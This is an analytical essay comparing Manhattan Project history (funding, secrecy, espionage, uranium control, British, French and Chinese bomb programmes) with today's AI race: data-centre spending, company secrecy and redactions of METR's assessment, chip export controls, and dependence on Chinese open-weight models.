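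Chinese state funding is harder to measure, because it reaches AI companies through ministries, provinces, state banks and investment funds, and no official total covers them all. The nearest available measure is total Chinese spending on data centres, public and private, which Roeloffs, in *U.S. AI Spending to Reach 2% of GDP*, puts at about 0.4% of the country's GDP, or some $80 billion. The state spends only part of that, but the figure excludes chip factories and research, which the government also supports. Chinese spending on data centres is about the same share of GDP as US spending on the Manhattan Project was in 1944.

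The conversions to 2026 dollars below use consumer prices and are approximate.

| Spending | 2026 dollars | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, total to the end of 1945 | $36 billion | 0.84% of one year's GDP |
| Manhattan Project, 1944 | $18 billion | 0.42% |
| US nuclear weapons, yearly average, 1940–96 | $200 billion | 2.5% |
| Four largest US companies, capital expenditure, 2026 | $720–740 billion | 2.3% |
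| US AI data centres, yearly rate in early 2026 | $250 billion | 0.8% |
| Data centres in China, public and private, per year | $80 billion | 0.4% of China's GDP |
| Genesis Mission, all federal commitments | $5 billion | 0.02% |
| Pentagon contribution to Genesis, 2027 | $1.3 billion | 0.004% |
| Energy Department AI office, 2027 request | $1.2 billion | 0.004% |

### What a government project could buy

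In July 2025, Berg and Ho estimated in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* how large a training run the US government could carry out if it pooled private companies' chips and spent the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo moon programme did at their height. The Manhattan Project's share, 0.4% of GDP, would give the AI project a budget of about $122 billion a year. They concluded that the project could carry out a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027. This run would use about 10,000 times as much computing as GPT-4 did and would come roughly two years ahead of the existing trend.

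However, the budget in their calculation is twice the Manhattan Project's. It is $244 billion a year for three years, based on the 0.8% of GDP that went to NASA at the peak of Apollo. They subtract a fifth for costs other than hardware and assume that the computing power a dollar buys, 22 billion operations per second at 2025 prices, grows by 30% a year. They also assume a training run of 100 days with the chips at 40% of capacity, and double the result because training can use less precise arithmetic. This gives 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations. The result is proportional to the budget, so spending at the Manhattan Project's level, $122 billion a year, would buy half as much, a little under 3,000 times the computation used to train GPT-4.

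Berg and Ho reach a higher figure, 3 × 10²⁹, by projecting the chip maker Nvidia's American sales and assuming that the project takes over most of those chips. The project would need 7.4 gigawatts of power, more than New York City uses on average. They think the government could secure this much, because power companies already planned to open 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired plants in 2027 and emergency laws would give the project priority. They are less sure about the time needed, because developers have to make smaller test runs before a very large one, and extra money does little to shorten them. A war over Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made, could also cut off the supply of chips.

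The four companies' capital expenditure for 2026 is already six times $122 billion, so a government project would not need to bring much new money. It would mainly put the chips under one organisation. Berg and Ho estimate that this alone would give the largest project four or five times as much computing power. But many of those chips now serve paying customers. If the government took them for a training run, it would have to replace the income that pays for them.

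### Whether money set the pace

By Ord's count, American spending on the bomb rose more than a hundredfold, from $15 million in the three years before September 1942 to $1.8 billion in the three years after. The second period ended with two working designs, so at first glance the money seems to have made the difference.

The money was certainly necessary. No country that spent less had a bomb by 1945, and Wellerstein argues that Germany's failure to move from laboratory work to industrial production mattered more than any gap in its physicists' understanding. But the American money arrived as the main doubts were clearing up. The British had shown in 1941 that a bomb could work, and Roosevelt gave final approval for building one in the same month that Fermi's pile ran. In 1940 the American committee was still thinking about slow neutrons, so a hundred times the budget might have brought the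 bomb forward by some months, but hardly in proportion to the extra money.

Spending also peaked eleven months before the first test, and by July 1945 it had fallen by more than half. The plants were running by then, and work on implosion, the hardest remaining problem, was short of experts. Los Alamos and the other research together took only 8% of the budget, so the government could easily have paid for more.

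Much of the rest of the money went to trying several ways of making bomb material, because the Americans did not know which would succeed. According to Ord, the uranium route cost about three times as much as the plutonium route, and the first bomb of each kind was ready within three days of the other. Plutonium alone would have produced a bomb on nearly the same date for a fraction of the price. But nobody could have known that in 1942, and if the plutonium bomb's implosion design had failed, the uranium bomb would have been the only one. Beyond a certain point, then, extra money did more to raise the chance of success than to bring the date forward.

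AI companies face limits of their own. Microsoft had the money, but in October it lowered its spending forecast for the year by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering computing capacity. Soto and colleagues identify the fast memory that AI chips need as another growing constraint. When factories cannot make more of it, bigger budgets mostly push up the price. A single company can still move faster by outbidding a rival, but higher bids do less to speed up the companies as a group.

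### Who can stop paying

A legislature can end a public programme if it knows the programme exists. In February 1944 congressional leaders gave the War Department what the Congressional Research Service describes as a "blank check" for a project they knew almost nothing about. Programmes Congress knows about are less secure. The Synthetic Fuels Corporation, a federal body that backed large energy projects after the oil crises of the 1970s, closed in 1986 after energy prices had fallen and the Reagan administration would not support it. The refusal to fund the Genesis office was also public, though it had nothing to do with the dangers of AI.

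Even a well-informed Congress might have intervened too late in the bomb project, because oversight has the most effect before construction starts. By the end of November 1944, when the Alsos mission had found evidence that Germany had no bomb, the Manhattan Project had spent about 70% of what it would spend by the end of August 1945. Stopping then would have saved around $530 million and left the country with very large, nearly useless factories.

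Private investors want revenue, and they can object at any time. After Microsoft reported higher capital expenditure in early 2026, its shares had one of the largest one-day losses of value in stock market history. Day and Bang (2026), in *AI race sends Big Tech's capital spending to stratospheric high*, quote an analyst who said the four companies carried on because they see a market that one winner may take, and "none of them is willing to lose". By October the companies had raised their forecasts by around $80 billion. Investors were still uneasy in November, when 52% of fund managers in a Bank of America survey expected at least one of the big cloud companies to announce a cut within six months. Customers were calmer, and none of the 180 technology executives surveyed by PYMNTS Intelligence planned to reduce their company's AI budget.

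Borrowing makes it harder to slow down, because companies owe interest whether or not they are training new models. Long contracts have the same effect, and by the end of September Google alone had committed to $924 billion of future purchases. Chips also lose value while unused. Mint calculates that if Google's parent company spends $108 billion on servers and writes them off over six years, it adds $18 billion a year in costs. Under a moratorium on training larger models, though, those servers could still run existing models for customers. The companies would keep their current income but give up what they hoped to earn from better models.

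Investors, by contrast, would pull back in response to disappointing sales, and the companies with the weakest finances would have to cut spending first, whether or not they were taking the greatest risks.

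## What secrecy delayed and what leaked

A government or company can try to stay ahead of a rival by hiding what it knows. American secrecy slowed the Soviet bomb programme somewhat, but spies made up a year or two of the delay. Most of the American lead came from the years it takes to build reactors and mines. AI companies now also hide their methods to protect leads that last months.

### Szilard's pact and the French refusal

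Leo Szilard wanted to restrict nuclear research even before anyone had discovered fission. He thought of the chain reaction in 1933, patented it and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) recounts that leading British physicists thought his chain reaction unworkable, which was true of the versions he then had in mind, and suspected that he wanted to make money from the patent.

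In January 1939, after the news of fission, Szilard asked Enrico Fermi in New York to keep such work secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" Szilard recalled that both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought this meant playing down an unlikely possibility, while he himself thought it meant assuming the worst. On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris about the danger of bombs and said he might cable later to propose withholding papers. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot-Curie about his own uranium experiments without mentioning secrecy, so the French had good reason to think he would publish first if they waited. No cable came for weeks, and in March the French reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons.

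Fermi and Szilard had found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia, and then asked the journal to delay printing them. Szilard's friends cabled Paris to propose a wider delay. Scientists would submit papers as usual to establish who had been first, journals would postpone publication, and manuscripts would circulate among cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark. Two prominent British physicists supported the plan, and a group in Washington promised to join. Niels Bohr went along with it, though he doubted that anyone could keep such results from military experts.

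Joliot-Curie refused. He believed in open science, and his team thought a bomb was many years away but nuclear power much closer. They needed credit for their discoveries to raise money for reactors. They also found it hard to believe that every laboratory would keep an unprecedented pact, especially one that seemed to come from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia University. This was a trust dilemma like the one Katzke and Futerman describe, in which holding back makes sense only if the others do too.

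On 22 April the French published the number of neutrons released per fission, and the German war office started its secret project within days. MIRI's *New report*, which summarises Katja Grace's study of Szilard, concludes that Joliot-Curie's publication caused several powers to start nuclear weapons programmes. That may overstate one team's influence. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, 1986) reports that it was common knowledge in 1939 that a hugely destructive bomb had come closer. Ord adds that Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Oppenheimer had each thought of the chain reaction within about a week. But few laboratories could have made the difficult neutron measurement, so a secrecy pact might have delayed the others by some months.

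### The journals fall silent

Szilard had more success in 1940. He persuaded Fermi to withhold his finding that graphite works well for slowing neutrons, and the physicist Louis Turner to withhold a paper on the idea of a plutonium bomb. German physicists had measured graphite incorrectly, perhaps because their samples were impure. They never discovered the mistake and had to rely on scarce heavy water.

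This looks like the campaign's clearest success, but Soviet physicists published a correct result for graphite in the *Physical Review* the same year, and the Germans apparently missed it. Grace thinks Szilard probably slowed the German project, though this may not have mattered much because the project fell far behind for other reasons.

By mid-1940, American physicists were censoring themselves fairly thoroughly. Glenn Seaborg and his colleagues submitted their first report on plutonium in January 1941, but the *Physical Review* printed it only after the war. According to APS News (2024), before the journal printed it, the editor sent the president of the American Physical Society a list of 18 nuclear letters and articles so that he could block publication if he thought it unwise.

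Barak notes that physicists in Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union noticed that their American colleagues had stopped publishing in journals, and guessed from this that the United States had a major fission project. One of them, the young Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov, wrote to Stalin in April 1942 to press for work on uranium. He complained that the main argument against it was that success would be too good to be true.

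Soviet intelligence already had stronger evidence. John Cairncross, private secretary to a British minister, had sent Moscow a summary of the MAUD report in September 1941, seven months before Flyorov's letter. The missing papers may therefore have mattered mainly because they let someone who was not a spy confirm the intelligence.

### Compartments and a Congress kept out

Manhattan Project managers divided the work into compartments and told people only what they needed for their own jobs. Most workers never knew what they were helping to make. This limited what a construction worker or machine operator could give away, and also who could object. Fewer than a dozen people considered wartime policy on the bomb, and Vannevar Bush told the scientists not to discuss policy.

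Bush kept Congress out as well. In December 1942 he wrote to Roosevelt that defending the budget before an appropriations committee would be "ruinous to the essential secrecy" of the project. The first money came from funds the president could spend as he chose. Officials turned away members of Congress who asked what was using so much money and material, including Senator Harry Truman, who later approved the bomb's use as president. They also turned away Representative Albert Engel, who threatened to raise the matter on the House floor but eventually gave in.

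Wellerstein links this secrecy to later mistakes. With very little discussion, the bomb's purpose changed from deterring Germany to attacking Japan. The government also ended the war without a coherent policy on atomic energy, believing that the bomb depended on a single secret and that the American monopoly would last.

Germany and Japan never learned much about the project, which defenders of the secrecy system can cite in its favor. Wellerstein attributes this largely to the two countries' poor intelligence services, which missed several prominent leaks, and notes that the same precautions did not keep out Stalin's spies.

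### What the spies saved

Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist, joined the British bomb programme in 1941 and moved to Los Alamos in August 1944. Theodore Hall, an American physicist there, described the implosion bomb to the Soviets in October 1944. In Ord's chronology, the Soviets learned of implosion in March 1945, so Hall's report may have taken months to reach or convince their scientists. Fuchs gave the Soviets a very detailed account in October 1945. Soviet recruiters seldom offered physicists money. They appealed to the good of the world, and during the war they represented an American ally.

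The most useful leak may have been about reactors. Soviet physicists had considered only a uniform mixture of uranium and a neutron-slowing material, and in 1940 they calculated that such a reactor would need enriched uranium, which they could not make. In March 1943 spies, probably including Fuchs, reported that the Americans and British were designing reactors for natural uranium. The Soviets reconsidered and almost immediately found the right arrangement, with lumps of uranium spaced throughout the material. They also learned that this kind of reactor would make plutonium, and that plutonium could fuel a bomb.

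Historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union one to two years in building an atomic bomb. Richard Rhodes, a historian of the atomic and hydrogen bombs, favours two, mainly because the Soviets learned about plutonium in March 1943 instead of August 1945. By these estimates, the first Soviet test would have come in 1950 or 1951 without spies, rather than in 1949, and the American lead would have lasted five or six years rather than four.

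This estimate is rough, because information saves time only if a country has the materials to use it. Igor Kurchatov, the head of the Soviet programme, thought that uranium captured in Germany had brought forward his first plutonium reactor by about a year. After Fuchs's detailed report on the implosion bomb, the Soviets still needed almost four years to test one, because by then they lacked ore and factories more than ideas.

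The Americans gave away a good deal themselves. Groves expected knowledge to spread once the scientists went home, so he commissioned a public account, the Smyth Report, to establish which facts they could discuss and which could get them prosecuted. It came out three days after the bombing of Nagasaki and described enrichment, reactors and plutonium production but not implosion. The first version also included a sentence about reactor poisoning, in which a product of fission absorbs neutrons and can shut a reactor down. Officials removed it from the second version, but Soviet readers compared the two line by line and inferred from the deletion that the problem was important.

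After the war, many of the Manhattan Project's scientists opposed continued secrecy and argued that there was "no secret to be kept", according to *A tale of openness and secrecy* in Physics Today. In the autumn of 1945, nine physicists at the University of Pennsylvania tried to work out how the bomb functioned so they could publish the details, which displeased the War Department. The "no secret" claim was too strong if spying saved the Soviets a year or more, but the most valuable fact, that a bomb could work at all, had been public since Hiroshima.

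### AI methods become secret

AI developers used to publish much of what they found. Google researchers described the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in an open paper in 2017. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size, 175 billion weights, and the sources of its training data. OpenAI's March 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, its training compute and how the company had assembled the data. OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons.

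Outsiders now have to guess how much computation goes into training a model. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Anthropic's Mythos model, estimates that training took about 10²⁷ operations. The estimate is based on the company's overall supply of computing power, and the analysis uses leaks as a sign of the model's size. Without a reliable figure, nobody outside the company can tell how much of a jump in ability came from a larger training run and how much from better methods. Competitors would like to know this, as would a government trying to predict the next jump.

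Companies also use new models internally before they release them. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026 and that its staff were using such models in their research. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had warned in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before their public release. Some releases are partial. In September 2026 OpenAI said it would initially limit the strongest hacking abilities of its Astra model to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

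Developers can use an unreleased AI model to help build its successor, whereas a warhead in storage does not help anyone design the next one. A lead in AI can therefore grow while it is still secret.

### Open weights, copying and theft

Releasing a model's weights makes it easier for outsiders to check what the model can do, but the developer cannot take the weights back or stop people from removing safeguards. The release may leave out the training data and code, so rivals get the model without everything they would need to reproduce it.

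A rival can also learn from a closed model by distillation, which means training its own model on the closed model's answers. Suspicion of this has fallen on OpenAI as well as on Chinese companies. Mezha's *OpenAI та Anthropic провели взаємну оцінку безпеки своїх моделей ШІ* reports that in August 2025 Anthropic blocked OpenAI's access to its tools because OpenAI may have broken its terms while training GPT models. The same month, the two companies published safety tests of each other's models, which relied on the kind of access that also lets a competitor copy some of a model's abilities. Anthropic's tests raised concerns about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

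Theft would be far more damaging in AI than it was with the bomb. Fuchs's documents described a weapon that the Soviets still had to build, whereas a thief who copied a model's weights would have the finished model and need only enough chips to run it. Newsit's *Κοινή ανακοίνωση OpenAI και Anthropic* (2026), citing the Financial Times, places OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below the third level of RAND's five-level security scale. At that level a company can resist ordinary attacks but not foreign intelligence services. This is a good argument for guarding weights more closely, but a much weaker one for keeping safety results or the amount of compute a company uses secret.

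### What Anthropic cut from METR's assessment

Between August and October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It saw test scores for unreleased models, training data and internal surveys, and interviewed about 15 staff. In return, Anthropic could remove anything it wanted from the public version. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic cut most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to passages quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors.) METR could still say that cuts had been made and whether a finding depended on them. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR admits that the public has to trust its judgement more than is ideal.

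Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks METR worries about. This is a serious argument if METR is right that AI use explains most of a doubling in Anthropic's speed, because a published method could speed up every competitor.

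Anthropic had a conflict of interest because it judged what was too dangerous to publish and also stood to profit from keeping it private, shortly before offering its shares to the public. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and found that the public one understated how much progress was accelerating. Secrecy in the 1950s let Americans overestimate the number of Soviet missiles, but here it left readers less worried than the full evidence would have.

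Giving outside reviewers access might protect a company's methods without giving it the final say over what they publish. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space and access similar to that of its own risk staff, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can publish without approval, except for limited redactions of material such as customer data and some details of model design. But each outside reviewer is another target for thieves. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to public models and later probed its systems, apparently without reaching anything sensitive. Mowshowitz supports going further and having Congress subpoena the full evidence. Truman and Engel could not do this because they did not know what to ask for.

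### The cryptography statement

On 5 December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose. They did not name the affected algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They said the newer post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics, are unaffected, and they plan to move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027.

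Earlier that year Anthropic had published similar work in detail. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that anyone can check a full attack like the one on HAWK by running the code and seeing whether it recovers keys. A small speed-up like the one on AES is harder to check. A computer can verify a proof, but experts still have to confirm that the theorem is the right one.

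The public can do neither with the December findings, and it also has to reconcile two accounts of the threat. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic rush to tighten AI safeguards after finding cryptography flaws* reports that the companies see no immediate threat, while the National Security Agency (NSA) warned of a "significant threat". Both could be right if an attack is difficult today but replacing the old systems will take years.

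The case for secrecy is unusually strong here because defenders can fix the weaknesses, and the methods need to stay hidden only until they have done so. Szilard's pact had no comparable end point, because it would have delayed papers until scientists were certain that publishing them could do no harm. Attackers did learn from the announcement that there are weaknesses to find, much as other governments learned from Hiroshima that a bomb could work. But without the announcement, most organisations would have had no reason to hurry to fix those weaknesses.

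Anthropic and OpenAI independently found weaknesses in cryptography within months of each other, so it is uncertain how long the secret will last. According to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research. The companies argue that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, and their statement suggests that they are continuing the work.

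### How long leads last

The United States was the only country with the atomic bomb for four years. Its lead in the hydrogen bomb lasted three years, or less than one if the smaller Soviet test of 1953 counts. Epoch AI's October measurement put the best open-weight AI model six or seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability.

AI leads stay short because companies can study one another's products and skilled people take what they know with them when they leave, as the former OpenAI employees who founded Anthropic did. Followers in AI also have less to build than the Soviets, who had to build their first production reactors from nothing. A data centre that already serves customers can train or run a new model.

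Ord estimates that key ideas from the American and British bomb programmes leaked roughly two months to two years after each breakthrough. He argues that if AI secrets leaked as quickly, even under security as tight as Los Alamos's, the leader would have almost no time for safety work at the end of the race. Safety research would have to keep pace with the technology from the start. This weakens Aschenbrenner's plan to race ahead and use the lead for safety work later, though better protection of model weights could still preserve a few useful months of lead.

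Secrecy can also make a race harder to stop. Barak thinks secrecy probably sped up the nuclear arms race after 1945, because advocates of the hydrogen bomb could cite inflated estimates of Soviet abilities. The Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent* reports that Anthropic has said it would slow down or pause AI development only if other leading developers verifiably did the same. To verify that, each company would need to know about the others' unreleased models, training compute and rate of progress, the kinds of information companies now withhold. The United States detected the first Soviet atomic test from outside Soviet territory by its fallout, but a training run leaves none, so checking a pause would probably require inspectors with access to the companies' records.

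## Countries that built their own

A government can slow a rival by withholding ore, chips, machinery or expert help, as well as by keeping secrets. The United States and Britain tried to corner the world's uranium, Congress cut Britain off from American nuclear research, and the Soviet Union withdrew its help from China. These measures caused delays, but Britain, France and China each tested a bomb within about six years of starting work on their own. American controls on AI chips also seem to be causing delays, and they are pushing Chinese companies towards suppliers that the United States does not control.

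### Buying up the world's uranium

General Groves wanted to get enough uranium for the Manhattan Project and keep the rest from the Soviet Union. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Combined Development Trust* (2014), his staff secretly reviewed tens of thousands of documents to locate the ore. In 1944 the United States and Britain set up the Combined Development Trust to buy it. To hide the spending from Congress, the project sent tens of millions of dollars through Groves's personal bank account.

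The richest ore in the world came from the Belgian Congo. Groves bought more than 3.4 million pounds of uranium there in 1944 (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018), and a year later Belgium gave the Trust exclusive rights to the main mine's output.

In December 1945 Groves (1945), in *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves) to the Chairman*, reported that the Trust's countries controlled 97% of the uranium then being produced. The museum's history gives this as 97% of the world's ore, but Groves was much less confident about ore still in the ground. The Trust's countries had only 35% of the large, poor deposits that might come into use after ten years or more, regardless of cost, and Russia and Argentina had the rest. He wrote that complete control was impossible.

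Groves thought Russia probably could not use its own ore "unless costs of production are completely disregarded". Stalin disregarded them, and Soviet geologists searched Central Asia while miners dug ore in East Germany and Czechoslovakia. By 1948 the Soviet Union had enough ore for industrial-scale production.

The uranium shortage slowed the Soviets for a while. Kurchatov estimated that captured German uranium brought his first plutonium reactor forward by a year, which suggests that he had been waiting for ore. It is less clear how much of the shortage the Trust caused, since the Soviet Union had done little prospecting at home. The Trust's scheme could not work for long anyway, because a bomb programme needs so little uranium. Groves put the smallest practical stock at 100 tons, about 6% of what he had bought from the Congo in a single year.

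### Britain after the McMahon Act

British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, and in September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to continue full collaboration after the war. They kept the agreement secret, so few members of Congress knew of it when Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, usually called the McMahon Act, in the summer of 1946. The act barred officials from sharing nuclear weapons information with any foreign country, including Britain.

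Clement Attlee's government had approved a reactor to make plutonium in December 1945, so Britain was already moving towards a bomb when the McMahon Act ruled out relying on a joint programme with the Americans. In October 1946 two ministers told a cabinet committee that the country could not afford a plant to enrich uranium. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, arrived late and changed the committee's mind. An official who was there recalled Bevin saying that he did not want any later foreign secretary to be talked to the way his American counterpart, James Byrnes, had just talked to him. Britain had to have the bomb, Bevin said, with "the bloody Union Jack on top of it". A smaller group of ministers made the formal decision in January 1947.

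Bevin was thinking about Britain's standing with the United States. The military chiefs were more worried about the Soviet Union and did not want to depend on the Americans to deter it.

Britain tested its first bomb off Australia on 3 October 1952, five years and nine months after deciding to build one. The Soviet Union had tested its own only four years after Hiroshima. British scientists knew the implosion design from Los Alamos, but they had little experience of large reactors, and the country was short of money and engineers. The McMahon Act therefore caused only part of the delay.

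Britain regained American help by showing that it could build a hydrogen bomb on its own. In 1958, after Britain had tested one, Congress amended the law and the two countries began to share weapon designs again.

### France and China

The 1958 amendment allowed such help only for allies that had already made substantial progress, which in practice meant Britain. France had to continue alone. Some of its scientists had learned about plutonium in the wartime British–Canadian project, and prospectors had found uranium in France. The government approved large plutonium reactors in 1952 and began secret weapons work at the end of 1954.

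The Suez crisis of 1956 strengthened the case for a French bomb. The United States forced Britain and France to abandon their attack on Egypt, while the Soviet Union threatened them with rockets. Many French politicians concluded that France could not count on American protection. In April 1958 the prime minister, Félix Gaillard, ordered preparations for a test in early 1960. Charles de Gaulle kept to that schedule when he took power, and France tested the bomb in the Sahara on 13 February 1960.

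In the 1960s the United States also held up the sale of powerful computers that France wanted for its hydrogen bomb work. Partly in response, de Gaulle's government launched the Plan Calcul in 1966 to create a French computer industry. France had its hydrogen bomb two years later, but French computers did not become competitive. Within ten years the plan's main company merged with a firm controlled by Honeywell, an American company.

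China's leaders decided to build a bomb in January 1955, after American hints of nuclear attack in the Korean War and during a new crisis over Taiwan. In October 1957 the Soviet Union promised them a sample bomb and the technical data for making one. In June 1959 it broke the promise, citing its talks with the West on a test ban, and in the summer of 1960 it withdrew its experts. Premier Zhou Enlai told the ministry in charge to start from scratch and allow eight years for the work.

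Chinese engineers tested a bomb on 16 October 1964, only five years and four months after the Soviet Union refused to supply a sample bomb, and despite a catastrophic famine in that period. Soviet equipment already in the enrichment plant at Lanzhou gave them a head start, so they concentrated on uranium-235 and put off an unfinished plutonium reactor. The plant made its first weapons-grade uranium in January 1964, only nine months before the test. Losing the Soviet experts who could have finished the plant sooner therefore probably delayed China more than losing the sample bomb did.

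| Country | Who refused help | Weapons work began | First test | Hydrogen bomb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | United States, 1946 | January 1947 | October 1952 | 1957 |
| France | United States, throughout | End of 1954 | February 1960 | 1968 |
| China | Soviet Union, 1959–60 | January 1955 | October 1964 | 1967 |

These three countries all succeeded, so they make denial look less effective than it was. Sweden, which Groves had named as a possible challenger, had large uranium deposits and a weapons programme, but it abandoned the programme in the 1960s. South Korea dropped a weapons programme in the 1970s after the United States cast doubt on its commitment to protect the country and pressed France not to sell it a plant for extracting plutonium. Denial worked better when a country stood to lose more by angering its ally than it could gain from a bomb.

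### Chip controls from 2022 to 2026

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. It tightened the rules a year later. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says the rules are meant to limit China's ability to buy or make advanced chips "critical for military advantage".

American policy has gone back and forth since then. In 2025 the White House let Nvidia resume sales of its H20 chip in China. In January 2026 the bureau stopped refusing licences by default for some stronger chips, such as the H200, and began to judge each application on its merits, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS revises license review policy for advanced computing commodities*. In May it told exporters that they also needed licences to supply Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Quartz (2026) reports that the question was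 whether subsidiaries in countries like Malaysia had been getting Nvidia's best chips without licences.

Chinese companies could still rent chips in other countries. The bureau had once advised that its rules did not cover these rentals because the provider ships nothing to the user, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. But a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires suppliers and data centres anywhere in the world to get a licence if the chips will give a Chinese-owned company more than a set amount of computing power. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that the rule also covers training a model on such a company's behalf.

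The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. With that many, the final training run of DeepSeek's V3 model would have taken about five months, and newer flagship models need far more computing. The limit is therefore high enough for small projects but too low for work at the frontier.

### Delay and substitution

Moonshot, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, rents the chips it trains on and prefers foreign providers. It expects the gap between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing, according to Reuters' sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. One of them thought Kimi K4 might not appear until mid-2027. The company has already dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia, according to The Information.

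This forecast comes from unnamed people and assumes a complete cut-off, but the rule allows licences. Chip controls are also only one cause of delay. Z.ai missed its November date for a new flagship partly because American companies had become better at stopping distillation. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), says barriers to distillation slow the updates between major releases, because developers use the copied answers to refine existing models. He says limits on computing slow the large training runs behind a new flagship.

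Earlier controls had more effect on running models than on training them. In 2025, users of Moonshot's K2 complained of long waits, and DeepSeek reportedly delayed a model to avoid the same problem, according to Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them*. About $1 billion of banned chips still entered China in a few months. When Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers within two days because it lacked the computing power to serve them (Liu, 2026, *What is China's Kimi K3 and why is the US so rattled*).

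Chinese companies are also changing suppliers. Z.ai and DeepSeek have worked with Huawei to build systems around its Ascend chips. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that DeepSeek is moving its software from Nvidia's programming system to Huawei's. China still cannot make enough chips for training. Paul Triolo, a consultant whom VOA interviewed, thinks it will be clear in 2027 whether Huawei's systems can sustain a long training run reliably. Chan expects Chinese models to fall further behind American ones at first, but China's industry to become harder to cut off later.

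China was trying to build its own chip industry long before the October 2022 controls. But the controls gave Chinese AI companies a commercial reason to use Huawei's chips, a reason they had largely lacked while Nvidia's better chips were available.

### Chinese models inside American companies

The chip shortage also encouraged Chinese companies to release their models' weights. A company that cannot serve all its customers can let them download the model and run it on their own chips, including American chips that the company could not buy. Releasing the weights helped Chinese models spread in the United States.

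In November 2026 two committees of the House of Representatives warned that American businesses were becoming dependent on Chinese AI models. Their report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) finds that companies choose these models because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best. Airbnb uses versions of Alibaba's Qwen for about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The delivery company DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models and thinks replacing one of them, which is built into a larger system, could take six months.

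The committees compare this to the spread of Huawei's telephone equipment, which Congress later paid $5 billion to remove. They consider AI models harder to deal with because a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products. Their 12 recommendations include an American open-weight programme and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

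Dependence on a downloaded model is milder than dependence on ore or chips. Airbnb and DoorDash decide how they run the models and have paid the developers nothing, and no one in China can take the copies back. China could stop releasing new versions, and the committees say it has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its best models. American users would then fall behind gradually and would have time to switch. The committees are more concerned about security, because ordinary tests may miss harmful behaviour in a model.

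### Europe and South Korea

Allies of the United States are also trying to depend on it less. The European Union plans up to seven "gigafactories", data centres with at least 100,000 advanced chips each. KSL's *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* reports that European leaders fear other countries could use technology Europe depends on against it. The leaders are offering $11.4 billion of public money and hope to attract twice that from investors.

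The plan is moving slowly. The EU's supercomputing body, EuroHPC JU, plans to select consortia in early 2027 and have the sites operating within 18 months of selection, with most of the public money coming from the 2028–35 budget (*The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call*, 2026). It has since moved one deadline for bids from November to February 2027 so that governments can approve their contributions (*Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia*, 2026). If each chip does the work of two or three H100s, the seven sites together would have about as much computing power as xAI's Colossus 2 had in November 2026, or slightly more.

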